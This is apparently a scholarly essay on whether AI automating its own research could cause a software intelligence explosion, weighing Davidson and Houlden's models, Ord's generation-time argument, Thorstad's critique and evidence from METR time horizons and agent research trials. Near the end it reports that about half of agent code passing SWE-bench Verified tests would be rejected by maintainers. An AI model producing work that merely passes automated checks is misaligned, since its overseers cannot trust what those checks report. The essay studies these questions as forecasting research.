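The first step is the same as the conversion elasticity, η. Davidson and Houlden measure software by the labour it provides, so their r corresponds to η times r in the equation above, with η set to 2. Without that doubling, their median would be 0.6 instead of 1.2. The worked example also uses 1.2, but as the value of r before any conversion, so an η of about 0.83 is enough to bring η times r to 1. On Davidson and Houlden's estimate, η has to be above about 1.7.

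Much of their case for acceleration depends on that step. They spread the probability for r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 58 per cent chance that r is above 1. If twice the effective compute were worth two copies rather than four, both ends of the range would halve and the chance would fall to about 27 per cent. With an η of 0.5, the range would be 0.1 to 0.9, and progress would never accelerate.

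Davidson and Houlden avoid the doubling in an appendix that counts only running efficiency. They lower the 1.4 to about 1 because running costs fall more slowly, raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for savings such as distillation, and conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1. But the appendix leaves out the three downward adjustments that together took r from 4 to 1.2 in the main estimate. Those adjustments are not specific to gains in capability, and applying them here in the same proportion would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

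The lower r is, the more the feedback depends on AI systems becoming better researchers and not just more numerous. If r before conversion is above 2, more copies alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, even on the Chinchilla arithmetic. If it is nearer 0.6, progress can keep accelerating only if the value for quality is high, and that value has the least evidence to support it. Ho and Whitfill add that intelligence might be worth a great deal in research, which would strengthen the feedback, but that a model that counts intelligence as an input should perhaps also count it as the output. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring output that way would lower r.

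### How much progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden use their estimates to simulate what happens after full automation. They define full automation as the point when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers that each think 30 times as fast. They run the simulation many times, each time drawing random values for the initial speed-up, the combined exponent on labour, the distance to the limits of software, and r. In each run, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero at the limit.

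To estimate the initial speed-up, they used surveys of AI researchers, which suggested factors of 10 to 28, and a simple economic model, which gave 15. They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements. They estimated that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits, based on guesses about how much more efficient human learning is than AI training, and how much more efficient than human learning anything could be.

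They find a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of overall AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year or less, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. They attribute half of overall progress to software and half to compute. With compute fixed, all of the progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

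Surprisingly little of the one-year result depends on the feedback. A constant sixfold speed-up, with no acceleration, would deliver six years of software progress in a year. Davidson and Houlden's distribution for the initial speed-up gives a 60 per cent chance of a factor above 6 and a 17 per cent chance of one above 20, which is the factor needed for ten years of overall progress in a year. Their simulations, which include feedback, give 57 and 18 per cent for the same amounts of progress. Presumably the runs that speed up and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The feedback is also weak in the median case, where each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits.

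The feedback matters more over shorter periods. A constant speed-up would have to be 18-fold to fit three years of progress into four months. The paper's distribution gives that a probability of 21 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the simulations. Fitting ten years into four months would take a constant speed-up of 60-fold, which is outside the paper's range, but it still happens in 12 per cent of the simulations. A reader who doubts the paper's value for η should therefore doubt the four-month figures more than the one-year figures, which mainly reflect a guess about the size of the initial speed-up.

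### The time it takes to go round the loop

When the exponent on A is above 1, the smooth equation has a vertical asymptote, so A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the worked example, it does so after 10 units if η is 1 and after 2.5 units if η is 1.5. Nobody expects an infinite A, and Ord points out that such a model can still describe much of the growth before something else takes over. But he argues that the asymptote depends on treating the feedback as continuous.

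Real improvements arrive in steps. A person or AI system has to think of an idea, test it, train or modify a model and put the new model to work before the gain can help with the next idea. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. By his theorem, A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many loops fit into a finite period, and A grows without bound as the loops continue. Solomonoff's machines satisfy both conditions, because their doubling times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

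The proof is that if no loop can take less than some minimum time, only finitely many loops fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the additions are. If infinitely many loops do fit in, A can grow without limit before that date even if the additions get smaller, as long as their total has no limit. Ord gives an example in which A is multiplied by 2^A on every loop while the time for the nth loop falls as 1/n. There is no asymptote, because the loop times add up to infinity. If the loop time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, adding only 1/n to A on each loop produces an asymptote.

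The worked example shows that the steps can slow growth well before the smooth equation reaches infinity. Suppose η is 1.5 but gains take effect only every half unit, or about every three weeks at the speeds assumed above. After 2.5 units, when the smooth equation reaches infinity, A with steps has risen only about 16-fold. The thousandfold gain takes 4.5 units instead of 2.3. If η is 1, the same steps lengthen the time from 5.0 units to 7. A high η still helps, but less, because a developer can't reinvest a gain before the loop has finished.

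Three weeks is also fast for a full loop. Ord lists feedback loops that take from seconds (an AI system redesigning its own scaffolding) to months (better training methods) to decades (new chip-making technology). The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. He thinks AI could shorten all of these loops a good deal but is very unlikely to bring any of them close to zero.

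This affects the two uses of a software gain differently. After a fourfold gain on the copies route, the same chips can train the next model in about a quarter of the time, while on the quality route training takes as long as before. The quality route by itself therefore can't produce an asymptote, whatever the value of η. A developer could use part of each gain to shorten training, but that would leave less for improving the model. Davidson and Houlden simulate this trade-off in a variant where training has to get faster as progress does, and their main conclusions hold. However, the variant doesn't include a minimum training time, and Ord's theorem depends on one.

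Progress can accelerate for a long time even without an asymptote. Ord sketches a path on which growth first speeds up as AI shortens the loop. Growth then settles at a fast but constant rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as software approaches its limits. The first phase would count as a software intelligence explosion in the sense used here, which requires only acceleration. Ord notes that progress could be dangerous even without acceleration, since a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year.

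### What local measurements can establish

Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, a developer can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out by measuring how the growth rate changes as A rises over some period. Many people would take a rising growth rate as a sign of an explosion, but whether there is an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the feedback, and growth can speed up or slow down later. If A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continues, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Even a doubling time that shrinks towards zero doesn't guarantee an asymptote, because A can grow by more on each loop while the loops stay the same length.

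Ord still counts an accelerating growth rate as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that companies also track how the acceleration is changing and how long each loop takes, and that governments might require them to report generation times. These measurements would have to be fairly precise to be of much use near the threshold, and current estimates of r fall on both sides of it, with 0.96 from one kind of data and 1.4 from another.

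The same limit applies to η. Suppose a developer found that its AI systems' research labour quadrupled over one doubling of software efficiency. η would then be 2, and with an r of 0.6 progress would be accelerating at that point. If each of the next ten doublings increased labour only 2.5-fold, η would fall to about 1.3 and progress would slow down, even though each new system was a much better researcher than the one before.

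## Whether the assumption is the old premise in a new form

The feedback equation contains a counterpart of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Suppose software efficiency rises by 10 per cent. Research labour then rises by about η times 10 per cent, and once cumulative research has grown in the same proportion, efficiency rises by a further η × r times 10 per cent. Each gain leads to another at least as large only if η × r is at least 1, which is also the threshold at which growth stops slowing down. If η × r is 0.5, each gain is half the previous one, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, where the total gain levels off at 21 per cent.

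The assumption doesn't exactly match the old premise, because Chalmers's series counts only what each machine designs as its successor, whereas the researchers in the equation keep working after each gain. Efficiency therefore still rises without limit when η × r is below 1. In the slowest worked example of this kind, it reached a thousandfold gain after about 21 months. The new models can thus predict very large gains where Chalmers's argument would predict almost none.

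This correspondence concerns only whether the returns die away. The returns on a savings account with compound interest don't die away either, but the account isn't intelligent. Good's premise also requires a single quantity that ranks systems, and systems with more of it must be able to create what systems with less could not. The copies route and the quality route differ on both points.

### More researchers of the same quality

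If additional effective compute goes to running more copies of a system, the number of researchers grows, but they are all equally good. This gives a single ordering, which ranks workforces by size rather than individual systems by ability.

A larger workforce also creates nothing that a smaller one could not eventually create. If the workforce never grows and β is 0.5, the feedback equation makes efficiency rise roughly as the square of time, so it eventually passes any given level. A human team of constant size that starts out doubling efficiency every eight months needs about 59 years for a thousandfold gain. An AI workforce that starts eight times as fast and grows in step with efficiency needs about seven months (with a λ of 0.6), but it arrives at the same software. Chalmers's version of Good's argument, by contrast, requires a machine that can design something more intelligent than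 anything people can design.

Human history offers a precedent for this kind of acceleration. Ord's paper for Forethought describes the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology and allowed the population to grow further. The AI theorist Yudkowsky adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that essentially the same kind of brain has produced all known technological progress. So growth can accelerate for a very long time without anyone becoming more intelligent.

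This kind of growth can also stop. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes a 1960 model that extended the same pattern and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100, because better technology stopped producing proportionately more people. The copies route could fail in the same way, since it assumes that better software will keep producing proportionately more researchers. This weakness does not depend on how intelligent the researchers are.

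Both Yudkowsky and Thorstad treat purely economic accelerations as a separate subject and set them aside. Yudkowsky's example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of human brains and the world economy doubles every few months. He points out that no one in the model is smarter than existing people. Thorstad says in a footnote that weaker economic claims are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration. Chalmers also distinguished the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion. Ord calls what the efficiency models describe a labour explosion. This fits the distinction that both defenders and critics of the old argument have made.

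Part of Good's premise remains in the starting condition, however. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that AI has already automated AI research, and on that basis makes cognitive labour proportional to the level of software. The model therefore starts with the design ability that Good included in his definition of the machine. Its assumption is much smaller than Good's because it covers only one occupation. It is also explicitly conditional, so a reader who doubts that AI will ever automate AI research can still accept the calculation. But it is still an assumption about generality, because AI research requires a broad set of abilities, including writing code, deciding what to test, noticing that a result is an artefact and giving up on a bad idea.

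The model also has to remain general. If it can do every task in AI research today but not every task that will exist after software has improved a thousandfold, the copies will hit a limit that adding more of them can't remove. Human researchers have coped with a growing body of knowledge by studying for longer and specialising. This may be easier for AI, and Thorstad grants that artificial agents are good at holding a lot of knowledge. Ord's description of the efficiency models as a lower bound is therefore right only if researchers of fixed ability can keep up with a very fast-changing field.

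### Better researchers

The quality route is much closer to Good's premise. It uses effective compute to rank the systems, and it needs to specify how a model's effective compute relates to its value as a researcher. Chalmers assumed at least proportionate gains, whereas the modellers assume that a model with 10 per cent more effective compute does η times 10 per cent more research. η therefore measures the first half of the proportionality thesis, the step from being more capable in general to being a better designer. The parameter r covers the second half, the step from better designers to better designs.

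Expressing the assumption as a number is an improvement, because researchers can try to measure it and can use the rest of the model to work out what follows if it is less than 1. But this keeps the old assumption that whatever makes a system better by the usual measures also makes it better at research. Thorstad challenges that assumption in response to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer. By the same reasoning, one model could have more effective compute than another and still be no better at inventing training methods.

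Software efficiency also varies by task, and the quality route depends on efficiency at AI research, which nobody has measured. Two new training methods might each halve the compute needed to predict text to a given accuracy, one by helping the model memorise facts and the other by helping it follow long arguments. They would raise measured efficiency by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect the resulting models to be equally good at AI research.

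Salvaggio (2026) makes a related objection to recent claims about self-improving AI in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real but denies that they show progress in the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. The objection is incomplete as an argument against self-improvement, because the abilities might improve together even if only some of them are easy to test. But it seems right about what the quality route assumes. The modeller needs the abilities to improve together, which is also what Good needed from intelligence.

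The new models avoid the word "intelligence", which makes little difference because Chalmers had already replaced it with a capacity he calls G. This is why *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) calls the dispute over whether general intelligence exists a red herring. Effective compute can serve rather well as G because it has units.

Some definitions of intelligence would count the copies route as growing intelligence. By Chollet's definition, or Yudkowsky's usual one of efficient optimisation across many domains, a system that does the same work with less computation can count as more intelligent. Ord's efficiency explosion could then count as an intelligence explosion. This is mostly a point about words. A model that produces the same ideas on half the hardware still can't design anything it couldn't design before, and Yudkowsky says that definitions have no power over physical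 reality.

The quality route is in one respect a weaker claim than Good's. A finite η always equates a better researcher with some number of weaker ones, so the equation never describes a system whose designs its predecessors could not have produced. The quality route keeps Good's idea that general improvement in AI systems makes them better designers, but applies it to how fast they can design things rather than to what they can design.

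### Several kinds of work

Research labour may not be a single quantity. Researchers write code, run experiments, interpret results and choose what to try next (an ability often called research taste). A new model may be many times better than its predecessor at one of these tasks and hardly better at another.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects η. A developer splits its compute equally between AI systems that write code and AI systems that choose experiments, and research needs both kinds of work in equal amounts. The next model, trained with four times the effective compute, does the work of eight of its predecessors at writing code but only one and a half at choosing experiments. This makes η 1.5 for writing code and about 0.3 for choosing experiments. If the developer keeps the same split, research output rises only 1.5-fold, because the extra code is useless without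 experiments to use it on.

The developer can do better by moving compute to the scarcer work. If it gives 84 per cent of its compute to choosing experiments, research output rises about 2.5-fold, which makes η about 0.67. This gain depends on several mediocre judges of experiments together being worth one good judge, and Tadepalli's example of the first-year students and Alec Radford suggests that sometimes they aren't.

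If the next model brings the same improvements, eightfold and 1.5-fold, research rises only about 1.7-fold this time, even with the best division of compute, and η falls to about 0.39. After many such rounds, η approaches 0.3, the figure for choosing experiments alone. η can therefore fall steadily while every ability keeps improving at a constant rate, and a measurement made early, when code was scarce, would be too high for later rounds.

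The objection is weaker for the copies route. After full automation, ten times as many copies can supply ten times as much of every kind of work, so the mixture stays the same and one number can describe it. The remaining problem is that some work is harder to divide. Ten programmers can write ten programs at once, but the choice of the tenth experiment may depend on the results of the first nine. The equation accounts for this with λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, although a single λ is presumably an average over tasks that behave differently.

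Salvaggio also worries that copies all come from the same training. He argues that repeated self-improvement needs varied inputs, and that identical agents tend to converge on the same ideas. If so, a million copies of one researcher would duplicate each other's work more than a million different people would, and estimates of λ from human science would be too high for AI. But copies can also share everything they learn more easily than people can. It is unclear which effect is larger, and both concern how well labour combines rather than how intelligent each worker is.

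### What survives a change of scale

If intelligence has no natural unit, some conclusions about an intelligence explosion might depend on the scale chosen. Ord examines this in his Forethought paper by comparing a measure A with its logarithm, B. Suppose A is 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million in four successive years, so its growth accelerates sharply. For the same machines over the same years, B is 1, 2, 4 and 8 (using base 10), so it doubles every year and its growth rate is constant.

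The choice of measure matters for the definition of a software intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI progress accelerate. Progress in effective compute can accelerate while progress in its logarithm does not, and someone who thinks each tenfold increase in compute adds an equal amount of intelligence would use the logarithm. It matters less whether software is measured by compute saved or by research labour. If A is software measured by compute saved, and labour is A raised to a constant power η, then labour's percentage growth rate is always η times that of A, so the two accelerate together.

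An explosion in the stricter mathematical sense, with a vertical asymptote, is still an explosion when measured on a logarithmic scale. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does log A, though it takes much longer over each step. Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without bound in either implies growth without bound in the other. Choosing between similar measures therefore doesn't affect whether there is an asymptote. This result helps defenders of the old argument because it shows that the question can be meaningful without an agreed unit of intelligence.

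But it helps only if the measures are similar, and Ord gives examples where they aren't. In one, a system goes from making one mistake every 10 hours on average to one every 100 hours, then one every 1,000. The mean time between failures can grow without limit, but the chance of finishing an hour's work without a mistake rises from about 90 per cent to 99 and then 99.9, and can never exceed 100. If the time between failures went to infinity on some date, the system would only have become perfectly reliable at that kind of work. Ord compares this with the event horizon of a black hole, where an apparent infinity in the mathematics turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

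The same applies in part to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ord notes that a system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, at any length, but might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. He also doubts that a longer horizon would do much to shorten the feedback loop, because it measures how long a system can keep working rather than how fast it works.

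Effective compute may have the same defect. Ord argues that a system with unlimited effective compute would solve many problems but might not excel at every intellectual task. Where no program can rate the quality of an answer, current methods offer no clear way to train a model to give better ones, and performance might level off however much compute is used. Effective compute could then grow without limit while AI remained worse than people at some tasks.

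This affects the two routes differently. On the copies route, the number of researchers is proportional to running efficiency, so it rises without limit as efficiency does. Once AI can do the research, no fact about rewards or training can change that relationship. On the quality route, a model's worth as a researcher could level off while its effective compute kept rising, and η would then fall towards zero. Anyone who relies on this route therefore needs effective compute and research ability to be similar measures. That is a definite claim about how AI systems learn, and the definition of effective compute does not support it.

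Ord's argument is harder to apply to AI research, because part of that research is easy to check. A developer can run a new training method to see whether it reaches a given accuracy with less compute. Such tests are expensive at large scale and don't reveal which idea to try next, but AI research still has a clearer measure of success than history or management. AI systems might therefore become very good at raising effective compute while improving much less at other things. In Chalmers's terms, G would explode and H, the ability that people care about, would not follow. This outcome would fit the models of a software explosion but fall short of superhuman ability across the board.

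### Returns on reinvested cognition

In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a version of Good's premise that lies between the old argument and the economic models. He described "cognitive reinvestment", in which a system uses its cognitive labour to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then produce more cognitive labour. He asked whether each round returns more than went into it. He deliberately defined self-improvement loosely, to include an AI that earns money and buys more server time as well as one that rewrites its own code or designs a successor.

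Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942. Its neutron level depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced. With k at 1.0006, the level doubled about every two minutes. The growth was slow because some neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, would have given a k of only 0.9946 by themselves. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He describes an AI as "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for new chip factories. A software intelligence explosion is a stricter version of this idea, because holding the stock of chips fixed also rules out buying or stealing time on other people's servers.

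k and η × r both have a threshold at 1, but the thresholds separate different things. When k is constant and just above 1, neutrons multiply at a steady exponential rate, and when it is below 1 the reaction dies out. A modeller who reports that η × r is below 1 has predicted only a slowdown from whatever speed automation first produced, and not the fizzle that Yudkowsky describes for a k below 1.

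The fizzle assumes that exponentially more computation produces only linear improvement. If a million units of cognitive work improve a system by log 1,000,000, the gain is 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total to log 1,000,006, a further gain of about 0.000003, so the process ends almost as soon as it starts. Yudkowsky treats this as one possibility among several and cites mixed evidence. Each extra level of search in a chess program takes several times as much computing and adds a roughly constant amount to its rating. But the human cortex is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and people seem to get much more than four times as much out of it.

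Yudkowsky concludes that there is probably no single law for the returns to cognition, and that researchers should model each kind of investment separately and test it against history. The recent models do part of this by using separate terms for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find, and by estimating the ratio from data. But they combine all the ways of gaining labour into L, whereas he wanted separate curves for brain size, speed, population and algorithms. His approach would have preserved distinctions such as the one between η on the copies route and η on the quality route.

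Yudkowsky also thinks that human science gains very little from additional scientists, and that another ten years of work is worth much more than a larger staff. AI copies will face the same limit if the reason is that discoveries build on one another in sequence, but they may not if the reason is specific to humans. For example, a person can't copy a skill into a colleague's head, and Yudkowsky suspects that organisations leave room for only a few people to do important work. He admits that he has only a distant view of most scientific fields, so this is an impression, not an estimate of λ. He first took the match between Kasparov and the world as evidence that people think poorly as a group, but later added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' discussions during the game, which greatly weakens the evidence.

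His recasting describes the recent models better than Good's original argument does. It allows labour to come from quantity or quality, and where Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, it makes the outcome depend on a rate of return that might be too low. It still treats copies, speed and better minds as sources of one kind of output, and how much this simplification matters depends on which of them supplies most of the growth.

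### Whether the growth assumptions have support

For the sake of discussion, Thorstad accepts most of the old argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. But he rejects the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim, and that Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have not given extraordinary evidence for it.

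One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual rate increased eighteenfold. He argues that this difficulty lies in the problems, not in the people working on them, so AI researchers will face it too.

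The economic models also include the effect of ideas getting harder to find, which they represent with β, and Thorstad acknowledges that some do. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the workforce grows, and by this measure his chip example is surprisingly favourable to an explosion. Chips that double in capacity every two years double about 21 times in 43 years, while an eighteenfold rise in research is about four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. If improving software were like improving chips, even an η of 0.5 would be more than enough for acceleration. The drug figures suggest much lower returns, and direct estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

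The same data show why the modellers' method is better than Bostrom's. *Summary*, Harris's short account of Thorstad's paper, explains that Bostrom believed a roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If that had been true, any increase in the designers' intelligence would have sped up progress. In fact, the effort had been growing. Estimates of r account for that growth, so the recent models are less open to Thorstad's charge than the arguments he was criticizing.

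But β is only a partial reply. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's evidence is local, because Turing worked in the early years of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Estimates of r draw on more than a single anecdote, but they still cover only the improvements people have made so far, and Davidson and Houlden had to guess how r would change beyond them. Thorstad's objection therefore also applies to the new models, though less strongly.

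Thorstad's other main argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If he is right, an intelligence explosion would need hardware or software to improve absurdly fast.

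For the two games, the straight line comes from the logarithmic Elo scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Yudkowsky reports that Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 when it beat Kasparov, and that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. The difference is about 500 points, which is equivalent to odds of about 18 to 1. Thorstad challenged his opponents to supply a measure of performance that rises exponentially, and playing strength in chess, expressed as odds of winning, is one.

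This reply defeats Thorstad's argument from games, which uses Elo to show that intelligence isn't exploding. But if neither scale is the natural one, Ord's readers can't use the odds of winning to show that it is. The reply also doesn't apply to protein folding, weather and oil, where performance scores are not obviously logarithms of anything. Settling the matter for AI research would require knowing η, which is how much research a better model does, and the chess data contain no information about it.

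Thorstad's argument also doesn't apply to the copies route, because doubling running efficiency doubles the number of researchers, however slowly intelligence grows with compute. It is a serious objection to the quality route. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad asks in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The same question applies to a model trained with 33 million times the effective compute of another. It counts as about a thousand trillion copies of the weaker model if η is 2, 33 million if η is 1, and about 5,700 if η is 0.5. These numbers are so far apart that even crude experiments comparing better and worse models on the same piece of research could rule some of them out.

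## Evidence on whether models with more effective compute do better research

METR's time horizons are one possible source of evidence on whether compute is linked to ability at research-like tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, which is based on how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, including some machine-learning research problems. From 2019 to 2025, the length of task that models could complete with a 50 per cent success rate doubled about every seven months.

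Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the time horizons of OpenAI's models with the compute the company used for research and development from 2018 to 2025. They counted compute for training and experiments but not for running finished models, and estimated it from tax filings and Epoch's data, with some guesswork about chips and prices. Both quantities grew exponentially at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold rise in compute went with a roughly tenfold rise in the time horizon.

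OpenAI's algorithms improved over the same years, so this doesn't mean that a model trained with ten times the compute has ten times the horizon. To hold algorithms fixed, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within these families, a one per cent rise in training compute lengthened the horizon by only about 0.45 per cent. At that rate, ten times the compute gives 2.8 times the horizon, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

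Their theory explains the difference between the two results. More compute lengthens the horizon directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, by letting developers run more experiments and find better algorithms. If each doubling of experiment compute yields about 0.95 doublings of software efficiency, a value they take from Ho and Whitfill, the combined effect is 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.89. That is close to the one-for-one relationship in OpenAI's record.

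The 0.45 comes from 30 data points. A straight line fits them well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but a curve fits slightly better, and the gains appear to level off among the largest models. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The same analysis gives some support to using effective compute as a common scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which, with an exponent of 0.45, requires effective compute to grow nearly fourteenfold a year. After subtracting the growth in physical compute, Whitfill and colleagues attribute about 3.5-fold a year to algorithms. Ho and colleagues had found a similar figure by measuring how well models predict text. If better algorithms had helped models to predict text but not to do software tasks,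 the figure based on horizons should have been lower. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

None of this shows that AI's own research contributed to the growth. The main model treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, leaving out both human and AI research labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion. In an appendix they add human labour, but not AI labour, and find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The record up to 2025 therefore fits a model in which the value of η has no effect on progress. The 0.45 does not depend on the assumption about experiment compute, because it comes from comparing models with the same algorithms.

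### Tasks that a program can score

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that much of AI researchers' work consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and that these tasks now fall within the time horizons of current models. Results on tasks with a clear score seem to support this. In one Anthropic task, a model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

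It is hard to say how much better at research this makes the later model. Its speed-up is about 17 times as large as the earlier model's, but about 3.6 times as large when counted in doublings (about 5.7 against 1.6). Neither ratio measures how many copies of the earlier model could have done the same work. The speed-up also depends on how much waste the code contained at the start. Specialists have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code for a frontier training run, so a model that gets a 52-fold speed-up on a test might find very little left to remove there.

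Other agents (AI systems that work through a task using tools) have done well on problems of this kind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several cases in which agents outperformed human experts. In one, by Wen and colleagues, automated researchers worked in parallel on the alignment problem of how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In each case the agents had a fixed measure to improve and a program they could use to check whether they had succeeded. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, that assessment also concerned well-specified tasks.

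Automatic grading can also be too lenient. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* describes a review of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less clearly defined research. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a "tabular foundation model", a general model for data in tables, has shifted away from what is expected. The agents had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and the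 researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for running experiments on GPUs, its own computer and web access. The researchers gave the agents five days, then added a sixth when the agents submitted drafts they had themselves rated below the standard for acceptance. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers while they worked.

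The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in rented computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators beforehand what to expect, and nine of the eleven who answered this question thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own.

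Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers they reviewed, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The first agent had hand-picked its traits and data without a good reason, and its reviewer thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The second had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

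The agents gave up on good ideas too early. The first agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small experiments. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the work. Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

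That unspent credit matters for the copies route because an agent that stops with most of its budget left would not obviously write a better paper with a larger budget. Adding more agents that make the same mistakes would not obviously help either. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. This resembles Tadepalli's objection that no number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. More thinking at each step did help, since trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off produced much worse papers, but reasoning for longer does not increase a model's training compute.

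The study provides little evidence about how research ability changes from one model to the next. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a more realistic dataset but otherwise failed in many of the same ways. Even if both models are far below the standard for acceptance, one could be several times as useful as the other, and two rejections would not reveal that difference.

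The result may also not generalise far. The study used only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Each reviewer had also already answered the question in their own way. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic deliberately limits that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

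Kirgis and colleagues raise what may be the most important uncertainty, which is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is steady work on a measurable target. If it is mostly the latter, success on scored tasks matters more as evidence than two rejected papers, and Ord's point about checkable rewards suggests that the skills this work requires will improve fastest. But giving up on promising ideas after one small experiment would be a serious weakness in that work too.

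AI reviewers might help close the gap. They never recommended acceptance in the agents' self-reviews, and they found many of the same faults as the human reviewers. If AI systems can recognise good research more reliably than they can produce it, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues suggest this possibility but point out that both papers were poor, so the reviewers may simply reject everything.

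### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to agents fall somewhere between scored tests and whole research projects. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that success rates on these tasks had generally risen since January, although over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded and to estimate how long it would have taken a person.

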